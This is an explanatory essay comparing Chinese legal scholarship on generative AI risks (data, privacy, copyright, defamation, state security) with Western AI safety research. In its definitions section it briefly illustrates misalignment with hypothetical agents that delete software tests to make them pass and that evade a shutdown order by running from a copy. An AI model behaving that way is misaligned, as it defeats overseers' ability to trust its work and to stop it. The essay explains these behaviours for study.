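# How Chinese-Language Legal Scholarship and Western Safety Research Frame the Risks of Generative AI

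## The two bodies of writing and the words they use

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. Chinese regulators use the same term, 生成式人工智能. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, two groups have written a great deal about what could go wrong with such systems. Chinese legal scholars, writing in Chinese-language law and policy journals, have mostly covered leaked data, infringed rights, false information, bias and threats to state security. AI safety researchers in the English-speaking world have mostly written about systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and about the disasters that might follow. The two groups frame risk differently, meaning that they make different choices about what counts as a risk, who causes it, whom it harms and how to remedy it.

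Lawyers write the Chinese-language scholarship, while mostly computer scientists and policy analysts write the Western safety research, so any contrast between the two could come from the profession as easily as from the country. A lawyer in Beijing may have more in common with a lawyer in Brussels than with a machine-learning researcher in the same city.

### Chinese law journals

Legal scholars argue in law journals about what the law is and what it should be. In China, articles on a new technology usually describe the technology and the problems it causes, identify which existing statutes apply, and end by proposing new rules. Scholars write these articles partly for each other and partly for whoever will draft the next regulation.

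Most people find these articles through China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database developed by Tsinghua University and the company Tsinghua Tongfang, according to the China University of Political Science and Law Library (2019). Its holdings of mainland journals go back to 1915, and *WeChat uptake of Chinese scholarly journals* (2022) treats them as complete. Inclusion in such a broad database doesn't indicate a journal's standing, which Chinese universities judge using lists of "core" journals.

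In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) count seven prominent journal lists. Peking University Library has run one of the oldest since 1992 and now revises it every three years; the 2023 edition has 1,987 journals, 66 of them in politics and law. The other important list for legal scholars is the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, which Nanjing University compiles. Its staff choose from more than 2,700 social science journals, according to the China University of Political Science and Law Library's *Chinese Social Science Citation Index CSSCI Database* (2021), and the 2019–2020 edition had 568 in its core collection and another 214 in an expanded one.

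A journal's place on a list matters because scholars' careers depend on it. Caixin Global's *The Dark World of Chinese Academic Publishing* (2018) reports a law lecturer's complaint that university staff judge publications mostly by impact-factor rankings, which leaves young scholars struggling for exposure. Feng (2024), in *Leading the High Quality Development of Legal Studies with Scientific Academic Evaluation*, calls academic evaluation the "baton" of academic development, meaning that it sets the direction others follow. Zhang (2018), in *Evaluating Chinese Legal Scholarship in Journals*, argues that the lists do not pick out the best work, because the rankings rest on quantitative proxies and the elite law journals print too many papers from their own faculties. Core status is therefore decent evidence of what Chinese universities reward, but rather weaker evidence of quality.

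Readers outside China see very little of this legal writing. OpenAlex, a free global index of research that universities increasingly use in place of commercial ones, includes only 10 of the 66 politics and law journals on the Peking University list. Zhang and colleagues found that it had only about 18 percent of the articles in those ten. Someone abroad who searched OpenAlex for Chinese legal writing on AI could conclude that there was hardly any.

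*基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025), a visual analysis of Chinese research on generative AI, maps 486 core-journal papers from the CNKI database. It uses CiteSpace, a program that draws pictures of a research field from its publication records. The count excludes papers in journals below core rank. The most studied topics include large models, human-machine collaboration, higher education, data security and "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators adjust quickly as the technology changes. The papers fall into three themes: the underlying technology, its applications, and the governance of its risks. Legal writing belongs mainly to the governance theme, so far fewer than 486 of the papers are legal scholarship.

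A second survey, *A Review of AI-generated Content Research* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), seems just as broad. It covers healthcare, journalism, academia, education and the arts, with law as one subject among many. Its reference list also suggests that legal scholars took up generative AI quickly. The journal *Oriental Law* had at least four articles on ChatGPT or generative AI in its third issue of 2023, on subjects from liability to the power of platforms.

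### Who writes, and how their work reaches the rules

Most of the Chinese-language authors work in law faculties. Others work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution that is also a think tank, or at the Party schools, which train Communist Party officials and publish their own journals. Technology companies also run policy institutes whose staff write for the same readers.

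Several of these people help shape the rules they write about. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began as a censor of online content and has limited expertise in AI or the finer points of law, so it consults outside experts. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some offer general comments, while others "take the pen" and draft passages, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. Who is consulted depends largely on which bureau inside the CAC is in charge, since each bureau head has a personal network and may lean towards engineers or lawyers.

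Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, is one example of a scholar who helps draft AI rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists her among the notable scholars in China's AI governance debates, and she is named alongside engineers as a main drafter of a 2025 national standard on generative AI. Scholars also draft whole statutes on their own initiative. In August 2023, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model AI law, an expert draft of a possible national statute. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the academy as regularly involved in lawmaking.

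The influence of any particular article is hard to establish, because most drafting happens in private. The best-documented case comes from sociology. Chinese labour researchers had spent years surveying food-delivery riders whose routes and deadlines were set by software. In September 2020 a magazine drew on their work for an exposé that caused public anger, and advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the exposé was the reason the 2021 rules on algorithms protect such workers. The Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had a comparable influence on vocabulary. In May 2020 it proposed replacing the word "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", a phrase state media had never used. Twenty months later the CAC put the phrase in the title of a draft regulation, though nobody outside the drafting process seems to know exactly how it got there.

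The regulations came quickly. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see in a news feed or sets a delivery worker's schedule, on 27 August 2021. The CAC and three other agencies signed the final version on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. Draft rules on deep synthesis, the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, followed on 28 January 2022. Regulators signed the final version on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. The CAC then issued draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. It applies to services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China, but not to research and development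 or to business uses that do not serve the public directly.

### Western safety research and its terms

"Western safety research" is a looser label. Most of the work is technical and consists of experiments on language models, methods for training or monitoring them, and theoretical arguments about how a very capable system would behave. Think tanks also publish policy reports. Nearly all of this work is in English, and much of it never appears in a journal. Researchers post preprints, which are papers put online before or without peer review, and the companies that build the largest models publish reports on their own systems. In China, by contrast, university groups wrote much of the technical safety research and the leading companies published relatively little at the time of Sheehan's (2024) *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

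Western safety research grew out of warnings by prominent AI scientists that future systems could become powerful enough to endanger humanity. Those warnings also led the British and American governments to set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Many people in both countries think this is the wrong emphasis and would rather policymakers dealt with the harms AI already causes, such as those from biased sentencing software.

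Some of the field's terms are easy to confuse. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. For example, a programmer asks an AI agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. *Loss of control* (失控) means that a system no longer acts as intended, or that people can no longer supervise and stop it. An operator might order an agent to shut down, only for it to keep running from a copy it has made on another server. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions, as when a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen that kills millions. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. In the second case, people could survive in a world where machines run the economy and the armies and no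 human decision can change that.

Misalignment and catastrophe can occur separately. The deleted tests are a case of misalignment that wasted only an afternoon of someone's time. The pathogen is a catastrophe, but it involves no misalignment because the model did just what its user asked. Safety researchers have worried most about the two together, in a misaligned system so capable that nobody can correct it.

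Chinese authors usually render alignment as 价值对齐, literally "value alignment". The phrase doesn't specify whose values the system should have. They could be the user's, the company's, society's or the state's.

Not everyone who contributes to Western safety research is Western. In October 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper on extreme AI risks that warned of "large-scale loss of life" and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Sheehan points out that their coauthors included Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University who chaired an expert committee that wrote ethical norms for AI under China's science ministry.

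### One word for safety and security

In English-language writing on AI, "safety" usually concerns the harm a system might do through accident or misuse, and "security" concerns protection against attackers or protection of the state. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers all of these meanings, so readers have to infer the intended one from context, which is sometimes ambiguous.

In a 2018 speech, Xi Jinping gave the instruction 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. One translation is "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable", but 安全 can mean either "safe" or "secure". Xi could therefore have been asking for systems that behave as designed and stay under their operators' control, or for technology that stays under the country's control and that no foreign power can cut off or tamper with. Sheehan writes "safe/secure" when he cannot tell which is meant. He thinks that Chinese leaders who used the phrase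 over the years had national security and sovereign control in mind more than technical safety.

Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety", and they don't all choose the same word. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Standardization Administration of China standard that Zhang Linghan helped to draft, has a subtitle that the Chinese drafters translated as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed "security" to "safety" in its 2026 translation, explaining that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

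That is a sensible test, but one could also choose between "safety" and "security" by asking what a rule protects. The standard lists 31 types of risk and uses 29 of them to define "illegal and unhealthy" information. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that offences against the Party-state's "core socialist values" are at the top of the list, and concludes that political security comes first. If a chatbot expresses a forbidden political opinion when no one has attacked it, that is a safety failure by the Georgetown test. But the rule it breaks protects the political order, so by the second test "security" looks like the better word. An English-speaking safety researcher who saw only the Georgetown title would probably expect a document about something else.

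The reverse confusion can also occur. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" for what most English readers would call safety, in a passage that goes from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

A third solution is to print both words. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses *anquan* once and whose English version uses "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to the 2025 standard, and so probably understood the word in the standard's sense. The overlap is real, but a company can help write censorship rules and still worry about losing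 control of its models. The official AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 has the same ambiguous word in its Chinese title, and the ambiguity also arises when diplomats from the two sides negotiate.

Law journals also have to choose between "safety" and "security" when translating 安全, since they print English titles beside the Chinese ones. In 2023 *Oriental Law* published an article by Liu Yanhong on the 三大安全风险 of generative AI, with ChatGPT as the example. In the English title, which Li and colleagues reproduce in their references, the phrase is translated as "three security risks".

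## The mainstream in Chinese law journals: risk as a list of legal harms

### How the standard article is built

A typical Chinese law article on generative AI divides the system into stages, usually the training data, the model and the output, and lists the legal harms that can arise at each. It then proposes duties for the company and remedies for the people harmed.

*类ChatGPT生成式人工智能的运行机制、法律风险与规制路径* (Yang and Luo, 2024) follows this plan closely, and its title lists the parts in order: operating mechanism, legal risks and regulatory paths. Its stages are preparation, computation and generation. Preparation brings data security problems and algorithmic bias. Computation brings privacy leaks, online infringement and fraud. Generation brings disputes over copyright ownership of the output, as well as leaked trade secrets and the unfair competition that follows. Some of these placements look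 arbitrary. Fraud, for example, is listed under computation, although a fraudster needs the finished output.

Other authors divide the process differently. Liu Yanhong, who wrote the *Oriental Law* article on three security risks, wants legislation to cover the whole chain "from data to algorithm to content", according to Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). *生成式人工智能数据训练著作权侵权风险及规制路径* (2026), an article about copyright, uses the stages of input, training and output. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), writing for clients of the law firm Han Kun, sort a company's legal exposure into an input end and an output end.

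The stages matter legally because the provider has a different degree of control at each. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, asks what damages AI providers should pay, and distinguishes training, generation, and removal after a complaint. Providers knowingly choose their training data, so Xu thinks infringement at that stage has nothing to do with the machine's autonomy. Nobody can fully foresee what the model will generate, and Xu classes the provider's fault at this stage as negligence. After a complaint, the provider knows what is wrong and has much less excuse for not acting.

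Suppose a company trains a chatbot on pirated novels and scraped social media posts, and the chatbot later generates a false statement that a teacher was convicted of theft. The novelists can bring a claim over the copying under the Copyright Law, the people who wrote the posts over the use of their details under the Personal Information Protection Law, and the teacher over the false statement under the part of the Civil Code that protects reputation. A lawyer sees these as separate claims, none of which depends on the model's goals.

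Xie (2025), in *生成式人工智能的法律风险问题*, follows the full plan in seven pages. Xie reviews the literature, defines AI, explains ChatGPT as "learning, computation, output" and praises its value to the economy, culture and government. Xie then identifies four legal problems, citing statutes and cases: leaked personal information, labour disputes, threats to state security and intellectual property. The article ends by recommending that companies register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, that legislators amend the intellectual property and labour contract laws, and that the authorities punish offenders more severely.

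The article also suggests that an author can fill in the whole template mechanically, without knowing much about the technology. Xie's labour example is a 2017 Shanghai dispute about a department-store employee whose work had largely gone to a resource-planning system, which is ordinary business software. The article's definition of AI also reverses the narrow and general kinds.

### The harms and the laws that cover them

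Generative AI fits existing law worst in the area of personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law relies heavily on informed consent, and lets companies use information that is already public only within a "reasonable scope". Huang Pei (2024), in *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制*, argues that both rules are hard to apply to language models. Developers cannot get informed consent for a process that is a "black box" even to them. Whether a use is reasonable depends on its purpose or on the setting in which the person published the information, and a model that answers any question for anybody is hard to justify on either basis. Huang would adapt the consent rule, rewrite the rule on public information and add administrative protection for privacy. *生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系* pays more attention to what people can do afterwards, such as having errors corrected or information removed where that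 is reasonable. It also recommends "model cards", short public descriptions of how a model was built and how well it works.

The Supreme People's Court gave part of an answer on 7 September 2026, when it issued 24 articles of Opinions on AI disputes, its first set of rules on the subject. The court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), presents them as an application of existing statutes. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), training a model on lawfully public personal information, within a reasonable scope, generally does not infringe a person's rights unless they have expressly refused. Uses with a major effect on the person still need consent where the law requires it. Judges should consider whether the model's function needs the information, how sensitive it is and what use the person could have expected. This seems fairly generous to developers, since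 most people will never know their information is being used and so won't refuse.

Data security overlaps with personal information but is broader, and also involves the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. Wu Jing (2024), in *生成式人工智能的数据风险及其法律规制研究*, discusses four kinds of data that raise different legal problems: pre-training text, labels added by human workers, material scraped from elsewhere, and users' conversations with the system. Liang (2024), in *论生成式人工智能法律风险及其规制*, worries about whether the sources are lawful and proposes "data transparency". The police already enforce some of these rules. Procuratorate Daily reports that they penalised a training-data supplier after a 2025 inspection for processing faces and other biometric information without the required impact assessment.

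Copyright raises two questions, whether the system infringes other people's work and who owns what it makes. On infringement, Xie cites a February 2024 judgment in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI platform liable for copying and adapting images of the superhero Ultraman. On ownership, the Beijing Internet Court has accepted that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion was protected by copyright, because the user had refined the prompts and settings until the picture expressed their own ideas. Wu Zongxian and Xiao Yanqiu (2024) argue in *生成式人工智能的应用、风险与法律回应* that the user should own the output, while Xie would give ownership to whoever contributed most, which might be the developer.

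The better copyright articles propose rules as well as naming risks. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, design a two-stage "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. At the training stage, the company would disclose information about the works it uses, respect authors who have reserved their rights, take no direct profit from the use and pay collective compensation. In return, it would not need prior permission or have to make the model unlearn anything. At the output stage, it would handle complaints, delete duplicate works from the data, reduce the model's tendency to memorise, obstruct users who try to extract protected text and filter output on request.

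In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, Xiong would treat an AI platform much like an older internet service, which must act once it receives a valid complaint. But if a particular prompt keeps producing the same infringing content, Xiong thinks the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters. This is quite an intrusive remedy, and it shows that legal scholars sometimes want to change the model itself. They start from a copied work, whereas safety researchers who want to change a model's internals start from how it behaves.

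The Supreme People's Court did not decide the largest copyright questions, which are whether AI output is copyrightable and whether training is a fair use of protected works. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the court's drafters thought the courts had too little experience and plan to guide judges through reference cases for now. The Interim Measures prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property, but they rank below statutes. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that courts can use the Measures to decide how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for finding infringement.

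This literature also treats false information mainly as a wrong to a particular person, while the writing on state security covers its threat to public order. A false statement damages a reputation only if other people believe it. In the text that the Shanghai Law Society reposted in October 2026, Xu observes that anyone who understands how these systems work should doubt their output, but that most users don't understand them and trust them more as they improve. Xu would keep damages low, because each answer usually reaches a single user, and would exclude downstream losses. The provider could send a correction to everyone who had seen the false answer, but Xu sees no point in requiring an apology.

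The same framework also covers deaths. Xu classifies the American case against Character.AI, in which a user killed himself after about a year of conversations with a chatbot character, as a violation of the right to life in which the damage is plain. Under this framework, the system led the user to harm himself, the company is the potential defendant, and the law can deal with such harms case by case.

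Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, considers who should bear the burden of proof when AI produces false personal information. If the defendant is legally a handler of personal information, Zhu would presume fault unless the company disproves it. Otherwise the claimant would have to prove fault. The Opinions give claimants a simpler route. Once notified by the person affected, the provider must promptly stop producing the offending content or pay for the harm. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explains in CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every answer in advance. A user who deliberately induces the system to produce the content is also liable.

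These articles sometimes discuss technical choices under a heading that would surprise a safety researcher. In *生成式人工智能的法律风险及其规制*, Zhang Lili and Hua Zhiyu (2024) say that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make false information worse. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Western researchers developed it largely to make models do what people want. They also criticize it, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, but they would normally discuss it under alignment, not misinformation.

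Bias gets less attention than one might expect. Law can deal with it most easily when someone pays a different price or loses a job because of it. The Opinions make businesses liable if they use algorithms to impose unreasonable price differences that cause harm. Market power is a matter for competition law. Zhang and Hua argue that the technical barriers to building large models will strengthen the internet giants' monopoly position, and Liu Yonghong and Li Wenying (2024) also list technological monopoly as a risk in *生成式人工智能的法律风险及其规制路径*.

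Criminal misuse is the only category that starts with a person who intends harm. Xie's examples include fraud and extortion with stolen personal details. *Criminal Risks and Prospective Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Hebei Law Science*, is surprisingly permissive for a work of criminal law. It makes development "the first priority" and proposes moving responsibility from platforms back to individuals. Moving responsibility this way is easy to defend when a swindler uses a chatbot to write letters, but harder if the tool is so dangerous that catching the individual afterwards does little to make up for the harm.

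### Twelve abstracts, counted

Twelve articles give a rough idea of how often each harm comes up. The table counts an article once for every harm that its Chinese or English abstract names. Ten of the articles have appeared already or appear in the table under a name already given. One of these, *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, from a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, separates the risks of training from those of generation. The other two articles come from *法律科学* (*Science of Law*), a journal on the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index. Su (2024), in *大型语言模型的法律风险与治理路径*, lists risks of content, data and algorithm security, infringement and dishonesty. Ding Xiaodong (2024), in *人工智能风险的法律规制*, criticises the European Union's AI Act and offers no list of harms.

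| Harm named in the abstract | Number out of 12 | Articles |
|---|---:|---|
| Insecure or unlawful use of data | 7 | Yang and Luo; Su; Zhang and Hua; Liu and Li; Wu and Xiao; Liang; Wu Jing |
| Personal information or privacy | 6 | Yang and Luo; Beijing Institute of Technology article; Huang Pei; Liu and Li; Liang; Xie |
| Copyright or other intellectual property | 6 | Yang and Luo; Beijing Institute of Technology article; Liu and Li; Wu and Xiao; Liang; Xie |
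| False information | 3 | Beijing Institute of Technology article; Zhang and Hua; Wu and Xiao |
| Bias | 2 | Yang and Luo; Beijing Institute of Technology article |
| Market power | 2 | Zhang and Hua; Liu and Li |
| Crime or fraud | 2 | Yang and Luo; *Criminal Risks* |
| Loss of control | 1 | Beijing Institute of Technology article |

The sample is small, not random, and based on abstracts. Even if it had been random, one article in twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1 percent to about 38 percent. The choice of articles also biases the result toward legal harms. All twelve have the word "risk" in their titles, and seven have the exact phrase 法律风险 ("legal risk"). An article about legal risks will naturally list legal harms, while an article about value alignment would probably have a different title and be left out of the sample.

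Abstracts also omit topics that the articles cover. Xie's abstract mentions neither labour disputes nor state security, though the article has a section on each. A few classifications are debatable. Su's "content" risks might well include false information, and the Beijing Institute of Technology article mentions misuse of algorithms without calling it a crime. Counting both would add one to each of the corresponding rows and leave the count for loss of control unchanged.

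Only one abstract names loss of control, which it attributes to "emergence", meaning that a model develops abilities nobody planned. It lists loss of control third among four generation risks, between algorithmic bias and misuse. For a remedy, it draws on "constitutional AI", a method from the American company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic developed the method to align models, while the abstract uses it as a template for regulating content. The two literatures apparently differ less in their techniques than in the purposes those techniques serve.

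The longest lists appear outside the most prestigious journals. According to their index records, the articles by Ding, Su and Huang Pei appeared in journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index. Those three abstracts account for only 2 of the 29 entries in the table, while the other nine average three each. Three articles are too few to prove much, but established scholars may be writing about a single statute or theory of regulation while authors elsewhere write the general surveys. If so, a reader who judged Chinese legal thought by the surveys would underrate it.

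### Why lawyers prefer specific harms

Working this way makes sense because a court cannot award damages for "AI risk" in general. It needs a harm that the law recognises, a person or company responsible for it, and a remedy that it can order. Xu points out that "damage" in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is a judgement about which losses deserve compensation, so even a real loss may not count. Scholars who take the harms one by one have to make that judgement for each of them, while those who write about AI risk in general can avoid it.

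General rules also suit AI poorly because AI systems differ so much from one another. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, compares self-driving cars with chatbots in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026). A self-driving car can injure people directly, so the Opinions put it under product liability, which depends mainly on whether the product was defective. A chatbot produces information, and its provider is normally liable only if the provider was at fault. To decide fault, judges consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, how much harm it could do and what precautions were technically possible. A single standard for both would probably be too lenient for the car or too strict for the chatbot.

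Ding makes the fullest argument against general rules. He says the focus of AI law has moved from whether machines will replace people to the risks that AI creates. The European Union responded with a single statute that covers both dangerous products and threats to fundamental rights. It sorts uses of AI into prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk, and adds special rules for generative AI and large models. Ding sees some logic in the classification but finds the grades rigid and unscientific and the special rules not very reasonable. He attributes these flaws to the attempt to regulate all AI risk in one way.

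Ding argues that China should instead regulate AI by context. Hospitals, carmakers and banks, for example, already have their own regulators and legal relationships, and the law should supervise whoever deploys AI there, or the product that contains it. The law should treat public authorities differently from businesses. If a business causes harm, tort law can deal with it afterwards.

Ding makes one important exception. He wants the law to regulate AI systems themselves and the companies that provide them on matters of national security and major public safety, with self-regulation for everything else. A rule against releasing a model that helps people design pathogens would easily count as a matter of major public safety. A rule against training a system that its developers might be unable to shut down could count too, though that would require a broader reading of the term. Regulation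 by context therefore does not rule out strict limits on the most dangerous systems, but anyone who wants such limits has to argue that a particular danger belongs in the exception.

Wang Liming, one of China's best-known civil law scholars, also treats the subject as a matter of tort law. Wang (2026), in *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对*, returns to the risks of infringement and how to respond to them, in a journal section on AI and the Civil Code that Wang also edited. Scholars have also kept writing about reputation since the first excitement about ChatGPT. Caijing Faxue (2026) opened its second issue of the year with an article by Cheng Xiao on liability when generative AI damages a reputation.

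Some Chinese legal scholars reject the list without adopting the Western alternative. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法*, complains that laws written around a list of risks follow public anxiety. Sun argues that people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, although several risks are much less likely to occur jointly than one at a time. The arithmetic is right, since if three independent risks each have a 20 percent chance, the chance of all three is 0.8 percent. But a legislator should also want to know the chance of at least one, which is about 49 percent.

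Sun's other criticism is more damaging, and it applies to regulation by context as much as to the list. Simple classification by field of use may be too weak for highly autonomous systems whose risks cross fields. Sun proposes that the law compare a system's capabilities first with its understanding and judgement, and then with its assigned task. The most dangerous systems would be those that combine great capability with poor judgement. This is close to some Western worries about capable systems, but Sun concludes that China should avoid overregulation and put applications first.

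### Inclusive and prudent regulation

Four of the twelve abstracts (Su, Huang Pei, Wu Jing, and Zhang and Hua) endorse "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎), the government's term for giving a new technology room to grow while watching its risks. In practice it favours narrow rules over broad ones, and trials over prohibitions. Wu Jing openly states the economic motive, that China should take its chance to "overtake on the bend", a common phrase for passing a leading competitor when the technology changes.

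Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, applies the formula to legislation in a Legal Daily interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had called in May 2026 for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. Zhi wants China to keep making specific rules for now and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe, because AI varies so much between industries that a comprehensive statute could end up as a set of vague principles.

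Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are to get data, algorithms and computing power flowing, with clear rules on training data; move algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking law; settle the liability of developers, providers and users; and connect Chinese law with global governance. He also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed, and procedures for tolerating and correcting mistakes. Dai wants a framework that defines who decides what, sets minimum safety requirements, and allows some trial and error beyond them. Neither discusses loss of control as a problem for the new law, although Zhi says the revised Cybersecurity Law helps keep AI "controllable".

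Legal scholars disagree about how long China should wait before passing a unified AI law. Mei (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, thinks the time is not fully ripe, partly because such a law should have a distinctive subject and method of its own. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, replies in effect that waiting already causes problems, because the rules now scattered across different branches of law leave some matters uncovered and regulate others twice. Wang wants a dedicated statute built around public trust. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, also want a clear safety floor, but partly to stop safety concerns from spreading so far that they hold back industry. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China still had no national AI statute.

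The main objection to inclusive and prudent regulation is that it postpones hard limits until they are difficult to impose. Several experts described this to Procuratorate Daily as the "Collingridge dilemma". While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but do not know what will go wrong. By the time they know, the technology is widespread and hard to change. Yao Xu, whose views appear in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), starts from the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects. Yao says the wider effects may become visible only after about ten years, and would legislate quickly in small steps.

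The objection is only partly fair to China, which regulated recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI within about two years. Providers of public chatbots there face hard limits on content and data. But the Interim Measures don't cover research and development, so those limits don't restrict what systems a company may build.

Zhi's test for when to pass a unified law has the same gap. He would consider how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing regulation works. These are sensible criteria, but they set no date or level of capability at which legislators must stop waiting. Because AI keeps changing, legislators may never understand its development well enough to meet the first criterion.

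Tolerating and correcting mistakes also works better for some harms than for others. A company can withdraw a false statement about a teacher and pay damages. Tort law does much less for a harm that kills a great many people, because no company could pay the damages and many of the people owed them would be dead. Of the twelve abstracts, only Liu Yonghong and Li Wenying's invokes the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers use to justify acting against serious or irreversible damage before the evidence is complete. Liu and Li want to use it to prevent poor data compliance, loss of privacy, technological monopoly and infringement of intellectual property.

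## Rumours, ideology and data sovereignty as matters of state security

Chinese law treats false stories that can alarm the public as a harm to public order, and much Chinese writing on generative AI starts from this kind of harm. If someone uses a chatbot to invent a train crash, the story can frighten a whole town, yet nobody in particular has a claim, whereas a teacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief can sue. This writing treats society or the state as the victim. The culprit may be a foreign company, a careless platform or a malicious user, and the remedies are content controls, police penalties and limits on where data may go.

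### Foreign models and Chinese data

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, summarises the national security argument in Liu Yanhong's 2023 article on three security risks. Liu is concerned about ChatGPT and other foreign systems that process huge amounts of Chinese data. If they do so outside legal and technical supervision, Liu argues, the likely results include ideological infiltration, violations of digital sovereignty and a monopoly built on digital hegemony. Weng gives these as examples of national security risks, so they may not be the three risks in Liu's title.

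Ideological infiltration means that foreign political values reach Chinese users through answers that look neutral. A student who asks an American model about Taiwan's status may get an answer built largely on sources that Beijing rejects. Digital sovereignty is a state's authority over the data, networks and platforms on its territory. Digital hegemony is the power of a country whose companies run the technology everyone else depends on. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China when Liu wrote, so any infiltration would have had to come through users who got round the restrictions or through other companies' products built on the model.

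Weng classifies Liu's article under "technology out of control" (技术失控), alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about machines that improve themselves faster than people can respond. The pairing is odd because Bostrom's concern is a machine beyond anyone's control, while the system Liu describes is outside Chinese supervision and may be doing exactly what its American developers intended.

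Other scholars approached the state's interests through competition between countries. *A Reshaped World*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, argues that leadership in AI will help decide how power is distributed, because it affects productivity, the ability to set standards and the control of information.

Concern about data has persisted. In *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径*, Song Yanmin (2026), of the law school at the People's Public Security University of China, names three risks of cross-border data flows: personal information may leak or be misused in transit, the generative AI industry may suffer, and the flows may endanger national security and digital sovereignty. Song wants a fuller system of domestic supervision, but also wants countries to recognise each other's data security standards so that data can keep moving.

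American politicians fear foreign platforms too. When Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok, supporters argued that its Chinese owner could collect data on Americans and covertly manipulate what they saw. Liu has similar worries, with the countries reversed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 based on the argument about data, not the one about content, whereas in China a statute supports the argument about content.

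### The legal basis

The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the relative absence of danger to the country's political power, sovereignty, unity and territory, to the people's welfare, to sustainable development and to other major interests. It makes the people's security the purpose of national security and political security the foundation. It also requires the state to keep the leading position in ideology, so Chinese lawyers who write about ideological security are using a legal term, though a vague one. The Data Security Law of 2021 similarly gives data sovereignty a basis in law. It covers data handling abroad that harms China's national security, and it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

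Article 4 of the Interim Measures applies these ideas to chatbots and image generators. Providers and users must uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. They must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or interests, harms the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers the promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, as well as "false and harmful information". Later clauses of the article deal with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and reputation, which are the concerns of the mainstream legal literature.

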